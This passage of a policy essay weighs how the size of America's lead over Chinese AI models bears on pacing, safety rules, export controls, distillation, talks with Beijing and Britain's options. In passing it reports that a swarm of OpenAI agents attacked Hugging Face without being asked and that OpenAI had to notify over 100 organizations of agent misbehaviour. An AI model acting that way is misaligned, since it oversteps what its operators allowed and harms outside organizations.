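| A Chinese model beats every public American model on Epoch's index and on held-out tests, by more than the margin of error | That the labs lead now in public models, and that they will lead until any later date. Also that their lead is unassailable, if both sides kept to the stated conditions | Whether American labs have better models in-house, and whether they can retake the lead |
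| A Chinese model matches Fable 5 by the end of 2026 | That Fable 5's level is out of China's reach | Whether China can set a record of its own |
| Fable 5 is still unmatched after 31 March 2027 | Tang's and Musk's forecasts. It would also count against a steady lag | Whether chips, distillation or chance caused the delay |
| The average wait falls by two months over a dozen independent matches | That the lead is steady or growing | Whether the wait will ever reach zero |
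| ByteDance and Moonshot keep pace through 2027 without foreign chips | That Chinese labs need rented American chips to stay close | Whether they could overtake |
| American labs pause fully for a year and stay in front | That a year's pause must cost them the lead | Whether a longer pause or a greater Chinese effort would |
| American labs are still ahead in 2036 | Every forecast that China would be in front by then | Whether the lead is unassailable |

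## Which policies depend on the answer?

People cite the American lead in arguments about slowing AI down, selling chips to China, regulating labs and negotiating with Beijing, but those who disagree about its size often want the same thing. For example, President Trump's former AI czar, David Sacks, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent both want to preserve the lead. According to 80,000 Hours, Sacks said that the US is "only six to nine months ahead of China", so "every month counts". Bessent, in a clip on Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), says that China is "trailing substantially".

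A policy depends on the lead only if some measurement of the lead would change the policy. For several of the policies below, nobody has said what that measurement would be.

### How much delay can the lead pay for?

Pacing, the deliberate slowing of frontier AI development, is the policy that depends most on the size of the lead. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed it in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He gives two reasons: AI has begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He wants companies to keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and he wants outside evaluators to confirm that they have.

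In a passage that Qian quotes, Amodei says that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead.

This limit is tight even by his own estimates. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capability could greatly reduce the risk. But in a second essay in November, he put American labs rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A slowdown by democracies alone would therefore rarely provide even one extra year. Getting the rest would require a wider lead or an agreement with China.

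The limit also depends on what "lead" means. If American labs stopped completely, the limit would depend on how long China would take to catch up, which is probably longer than its calendar lag.

| Meaning of "the lead" | Months |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3's calendar lag on Epoch's index, July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Amodei's range for the American lead | 6 to 12 |
| Catch-up time, using Gan's model and China's share of compute | About 8 to 9.5 |
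| Catch-up time in Gan's main case | 12 |

ChinaTalk argues that the US has more room to slow down than most people think, because China would slow down too. It relies on an estimate by IFP, a Washington think tank. The estimate starts from the leading American labs' 16-fold advantage in compute. Judging by how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, that advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months. IFP estimates that distillation lets China close about half of that gap.

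If American labs held each new model back for an extra six months, Chinese labs would lose about six months of new material to learn from, so the balance between the two might hardly change. The evidence behind the estimate is thin, as ChinaTalk admits, and holding back a model doesn't stop researchers from talking or hackers from stealing. Still, it is reasonable to expect that a follower that learns from the leader will slow down somewhat when the leader does.

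Qian replies to Amodei that nobody has said how large a lead would be enough. On a trip to Washington, several people told her that tighter controls on China would make them more comfortable with pacing, but none could say how far ahead the US would need to be. She concludes that the implicit answer is "the larger, the better", in which case the US will never be far enough ahead to slow down.

She is right that the number is missing, but it can be supplied. The lead would have to cover the planned delay, the error in measuring the lead, and the time needed to get back to full speed. If the delay is three months, the error three and the restart two, the US would need a lead that would take rivals eight months to close. These figures are only illustrative, but if a government published its own, critics could check them.

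Anthropic's safety policy has a similar gap. In February 2026, the company dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and said it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over competitors. If American rivals count, it will rarely have such a lead, because no model has led Epoch's index for 100 days since February 2024.

Still, Anthropic has since delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. Amodei called this delay "very substantial". Even if all progress at the company stopped for six weeks, which it won't, Anthropic would miss about 1.6 points of improvement on Epoch's index at the frontier's usual pace.

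Forethought, a research organization, argues that America's real advantage is its compute rather than its lead in months. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) estimates that the US has nine times as much compute as China. One leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart, which he estimates would make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. An American lab could therefore give up part of its lead to do safety work and regain it later, or match the speed of Chinese research with a fraction of its own chips.

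This is a good reason to think a short delay is recoverable, but Parrack understates the compute needed to match China when he writes that each American frontier lab could match half of China's compute with a small fraction of its own. Epoch's estimates for 2025 put half of China's compute at about 60% of OpenAI's. Matching a single Chinese lab would take much less, so the claim fails mainly if China pools its chips.

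Others reject the trade altogether. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sides with Trump, who says that "whoever wins AI wins". Alvin Graylin, a technology specialist, says in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin* that the idea that China would win if America slowed down is "complete BS". Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the US can't simply stop while China continues. But he asks which capabilities the US has to lead on, by how much and for how long, and how a small advantage in models would turn into military domination. Leavy needs to answer that last question, because a slowdown would be disastrous only if losing the lead temporarily would be disastrous.

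### Do safety rules forfeit the race?

InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Trump has used the risk of China catching up as an argument for lighter rules. The strength of this argument depends on how long each rule delays the labs.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law with five elements. Companies would assess the risks of their models, including those they use only internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and other evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's. The law would also limit how fast AI can improve itself and block models whose capabilities pass a threshold without matching safeguards.

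Risk reports and resident evaluators take staff time and require labs to give up some secrecy, but they needn't delay a model, so even a lead of a few weeks would survive them. The speed limit would reduce a lead more. Amodei wants a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model may help to build its successors, and Anthropic already imposes 14 days on itself. If each 90-day wait delayed the next generation by its full length, the delay would reach about six months after two generations, roughly today's measured lag. The actual delay should be shorter because researchers could keep using the previous model.

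In Gan's model, a rule requiring such waits lowers the leader's own risk of catastrophe but raises the world's if the follower keeps racing. This is because the rule slows the leader mostly toward the end, when models are most capable and the follower can catch up. His numbers are only illustrative, but the timing of a delay seems to matter as much as its length. A wait would be safer early on, while the follower is still well short of dangerous capabilities.

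An agency with the blocking power could delay a model by a week or a year. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, calls this power close to a license to train. According to Freedom Bunker, the entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam objects that Amodei writes pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who would control the kill switch. That objection doesn't depend on how capable China's AI industry is.

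But Parrack points out that racing causes delays too. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release set OpenAI back weeks to months in 2026, and the company had to notify more than 100 organizations that its agents had misbehaved. Rules that prevented such accidents might not slow the US down overall. This is plausible for the careful half of Amodei's list, though nobody has shown that the rules would have prevented these failures.

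The US government has been willing to accept delays. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were offline for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that the administration had been restricting frontier models with few rules and little transparency. Officials who accept those delays can hardly argue that every month counts when they object to a published procedure.

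Critics on the other side think no lead justifies continuing to develop frontier AI. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). If its makers couldn't control such a system, it doesn't matter much which country builds it first.

### Is a longer lead worth the cost of export controls?

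Amodei has supported limits on chip exports to China both when the American lead seemed small and when it was clear. In January 2025, when DeepSeek seemed to have nearly caught up, he wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, which ChinaTalk quotes, that DeepSeek's releases made export controls "even more existentially important". In November 2026, with American models clearly ahead, he asked Congress to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to cut off remote access to data centers. Zvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* lists three bills that Amodei supports: Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

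Amodei's argument is consistent if compute is what matters, and Anthropic calls compute the most important ingredient for frontier models. If the lead depends on chips, the chips need protecting whether the lead is four months or 12. InfoCom adds his other reason, that a longer lead gives American companies room to be careful.

But the benefit may be modest. In Gan's main case, slowing the follower's own research by a quarter adds only 1.5 months to its catch-up time. On his assumptions, that slowdown requires removing about 44% of the follower's research compute. Ending all smuggling would remove about a third of China's chips by Epoch's estimate, so it would add roughly a month. Chinese labs probably do more of their own research than Gan's main case assumes, which would make the gain larger.

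Trying to slow China's AI can lead to lost sales and retaliation. China supplies rare earths used in missiles and drones, and in 2025 it agreed to keep exporting them in return for lower tariffs. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that Beijing also used them as leverage to stop a proposed rule that would have put many more Chinese companies under US sanctions. Kyle Chan of Brookings notes that American data centers need many Chinese components. Measures against China's AI could therefore also slow AI development in the US.

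Controls also give Chinese companies a reason to build their own chips. Beijing has avoided Nvidia's H200s, which Washington offered to sell, in order to develop its own chip sector. This weakens the argument that looser controls would keep China dependent on American chips, because China can turn them down. It also weakens the argument that a ban on H200s costs America much, since China wasn't eager to buy them.

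The case for export controls depends more on how long the lead has to last than on how long it is today. If the decisive years come before 2030, controls can help greatly while Huawei's chips remain three to four years behind. If the contest runs into the 2030s, China's own chip industry may be the main result of the controls, and gaining a few months in 2027 will not seem worth it. Supporters who expect powerful AI soon and opponents who don't can therefore agree about what China has done so far and still disagree about the policy.

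### Distillation and open models

Measures against distillation are also meant to slow followers, but unlike chip export controls, they don't deprive Nvidia of customers or give China a reason to build chip factories. In Gan's model, halving what a follower learns from the leader adds about three months to its catch-up time, twice as much as slowing the follower's own research by a quarter.

If distillation puts China half a year ahead of where it would otherwise be, as IFP estimates, preventing it could double the lag over time and allow a longer slowdown. But if Chinese labs would have discovered most of what they learn from distillation on their own, preventing it would inconvenience companies' customers for little benefit. Uncertainty about how much distillation helps therefore matters more for policy than a month's uncertainty about the lag.

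Labs are unlikely to completely prevent rivals from training on their models' outputs. According to ChinaTalk, OpenAI says its own testers' success at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. But a programming model still has to show the files it edits and the tests it runs. A rival can train on those actions without seeing the reasoning, and programming is the skill that matters most for automating AI research.

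Beijing may want to restrict part of this trade for its own reasons. Chinese resellers send users' requests to Claude through foreign servers, and NDTV reports that the resulting data leaks have attracted regulators' attention. A Chinese crackdown on resellers might therefore do some of what Washington wants. American sanctions could make that harder, since Beijing calls the distillation accusations groundless and has promised to retaliate "resolutely" against further action.

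A separate idea is to restrict Chinese open-weight models inside America. In *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, Chow (2026) describes this as one of three choices facing the government after Kimi K3 came out, along with how tightly to control American models and how to spread them abroad. Chow, writing in a newspaper owned by Alibaba, said the lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks, but Epoch's later score for Kimi K3 suggests the lead was still over four months.

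A US ban on Chinese open models wouldn't slow down the Chinese developer Moonshot or stop a hacker in another country from using the models. It could protect American companies' sales or keep Chinese software out of sensitive offices, but neither purpose depends on whether China is four months behind or nine. Stricter limits on American open models would also do little to widen today's lead, since the best open models are mostly Chinese. They would matter much more if an American company planned to release a frontier model's weights.

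The lag between American and Chinese models gives defenders time to prepare for misuse. 80,000 Hours expects Chinese models to match the dangerous capabilities of the best American model about six months later, and those models will probably be open. Banks, hospitals and software companies have that long to fix the flaws an American model finds before anyone can download a model that finds them too. They would need to work faster if the lag were shorter, and a longer lag would help only if they used the extra time.

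### Would parity make a deal with China easier?

After their summit in September 2026, the US and China announced an AI dialogue and a hotline for reporting incidents. Amodei welcomed the hotline and wants Washington to seek further coordination while "holding the line on export controls".

Chinese statements suggest that these two aims conflict. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University told NDTV's source that if America wants cooperation, China would like it to remove "containment measures" such as export controls and blacklists, and that a dialogue on sensitive technical matters first needs "mutual political trust". According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's September essay as an attempt to hold China back through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". Neither Jiang nor the newspaper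 said that China would refuse to slow down, but both said that it won't help America preserve a lead.

Many Americans still assume that China would refuse. The host of The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI* reports hearing discussions, some with technical staff at frontier labs, that took for granted that China will never slow down or doesn't care about safety. His guest, Brian Tse, runs Concordia AI, an AI safety organization in Beijing. Its existence disproves the claim that nobody in China cares about AI safety, but it is little evidence of what the Chinese government would sign.

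The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes a model of the problem by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. Two countries race, and their choices depend on the capability gap, the winner's advantage, the cost of losing control of AI and the uncertainty about whether there is a prize at all. Four outcomes are possible:

- Both countries pause.
- Both race.
- Both would like to pause but fear that the other will cheat.
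- The leader pauses while the follower sprints to catch up.

The newspaper argues that Amodei has the last case in mind and wants to prevent it with export controls. In the model, though, the follower stops sprinting when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, and cutting its supply of chips doesn't make it more afraid. Sharing evidence about accidents would then do more to encourage an agreement than another chip rule. Statements like "whoever wins AI wins" would do harm, because they raise the value of winning and leave fewer cases in which a deal makes sense for both sides.

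Gan's model suggests that parity makes cheating harder to police. In his example, a pause holds while a country has at least 6.9 months to respond to a secret restart. If a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up, the pause holds until month 18.9, after which growing compute would let the follower catch up too quickly. A follower equally far behind but with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, less than the 6.9 months needed. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, and in the example even doubling the cost of monitoring makes cooperation impossible from the start.

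China's catch-up time is more likely to be eight to nine and a half months. If so, interpolating between Gan's cases gives a pause on his terms that would hold for only about three to nine months. Cheaper inspections would make the pause last longer. In his main case, halving their cost moves the limit from month 18.9 to month 31.8. These figures depend on payoffs that Gan assumes, so the direction of the effects is more reliable than the dates.

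A wide gap makes a deal harder to reach because the follower would be agreeing to stay behind. China has little reason to freeze an arrangement in which America has most of the chips, unless it fears AI itself or gets something in return. Near-parity would make a deal seem fairer and give America more reason to want one, but each country would have less time to react if the other cheated.

The record doesn't favor either view. The US and China first held AI talks in May 2024, when NDTV says the US had a comfortable lead, and held them again after the gap had narrowed. Between the two rounds, China learned how much it could achieve by withholding rare earths. That bargaining power probably affected the second round at least as much as the quality of Chinese models did.

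Amodei's essay offers four levels of coordination with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. Smaller agreements, such as a bioweapons ban or an incident hotline, are easier because they don't require anyone to give up a lead. A speed limit on self-improving AI is much harder because, as The New Indian Express points out, satellite images can show how many missiles a country has, but not whether a data center is training a successor model or answering users' questions. The 1963 test ban left out underground nuclear tests because nobody could detect them reliably from a distance.

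### What should Britain do?

Britain can try to build its own frontier developer, rely on American labs, or seek influence through its skill at testing models. The appeal of each option depends on the American lead and on whether America shares its technology.

A domestic developer would give Britain the most independence, but it is by far the hardest option to achieve. A long American lead makes having one more desirable but also harder. If the government spent its whole $675 million AI fund on Nvidia's B300 chips, at the $40,000 each that Epoch assumes, it could buy about 17,000. Even if each matched four H100s, that would be about 4% of OpenAI's compute in 2025, with nothing left for buildings, electricity or researchers. France's Mistral, which can buy American chips freely, was more than 20 months behind in September.

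Relying on American labs is cheap and gives British users the best models, as long as the US government allows it. The withdrawal of Fable 5 in June showed that it may not. The damage from losing access would depend on how far behind the alternatives are. If open models are half a year behind, losing access would set Britain back by about that much. If the gap grows to several years, the US government could use the threat of cutting off access to put strong pressure on Britain.

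Britain could therefore prepare to run and adapt open models on its own computers, which costs far less than training a model from scratch. The best open models are Chinese, so UK AISI would have to test them thoroughly before hospitals or ministries used them. This would give Britain a fallback but wouldn't put it at the frontier.

The institute is Britain's strongest existing asset. Kumari (2026) warns in *AI slow down* that countries outside the US-China contest could have less influence over the rules if the two powers treat AI as a race. Testing gives Britain some influence that doesn't depend on owning a model. But companies can ignore the results, and more money alone wouldn't change that.

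Britain could draw on Amodei's November proposals, which Parekh reports he also means for laws outside America. Parliament could require companies that sell frontier models in Britain to let the institute test the final version. A company could respond by leaving the British market, but that would be less likely if other countries adopted the rule together with Britain. Google DeepMind would find it hardest to leave, since its headquarters are in London.

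### What works if the estimate is wrong?

Protecting models from theft helps preserve a lead of any size. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if a rival can copy the weights or the algorithms overnight, and cites RAND's 2024 finding that frontier labs weren't on track to withstand a state's hackers. Better security would be useful even if China were ahead, because criminals can steal weights too. Amodei gives security as a main reason for delaying his company's next model, so in this case the same work serves both safety and competition.

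Whatever the size of the lead, it is also worth reporting accidents, letting independent evaluators into the labs, repairing software before models with strong hacking abilities spread, and measuring the lead regularly. None of these requires a long pause. Evaluators inside the labs could improve the measurements by recording when each model reached a given level of capability, which public release dates don't show.

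Other policies can go badly wrong if officials misjudge the lead:

| Policy | If the lead is shorter than officials think | If it is longer than they think |
|---|---|---|
| Slowing development | China may overtake before the safety work is finished | American labs skip precautions they had time for |
| Export controls | Officials relax them, and China gets the chips it needs to catch up | America pays in lost sales and retaliation for months it didn't need |
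| A mutual pause | Inspectors have less time to catch a secret restart than planned | Washington rejects a deal it could have policed |
| British reliance on American labs | Britain accepts costly terms although open models are nearly as good | Britain counts on open models that turn out to be too weak |

Whether a slowdown is worthwhile depends on how bad it would be to lose first place and how bad it would be to lose control of an AI system. If the two were equally bad, a slowdown that cut the risk of losing control by five percentage points would be worthwhile unless it raised the risk of losing first place by more than five. Someone who thinks that losing control could be irreversible, and that a country can usually regain first place, should accept a larger risk to the lead than someone who expects the first country with superintelligence to dominate the rest permanently.

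The errors also differ in how soon anyone would notice them. If America slows down and its lead turns out to be short, people will see this from new Chinese models within months, and the labs can speed up again. That correction works today but might come too late if AI research were accelerating sharply. If America races because it underestimates its lead, benchmarks won't reveal the mistake, because the labs would be ahead either way. The first sign could be an accident that a few more weeks of testing would have prevented.
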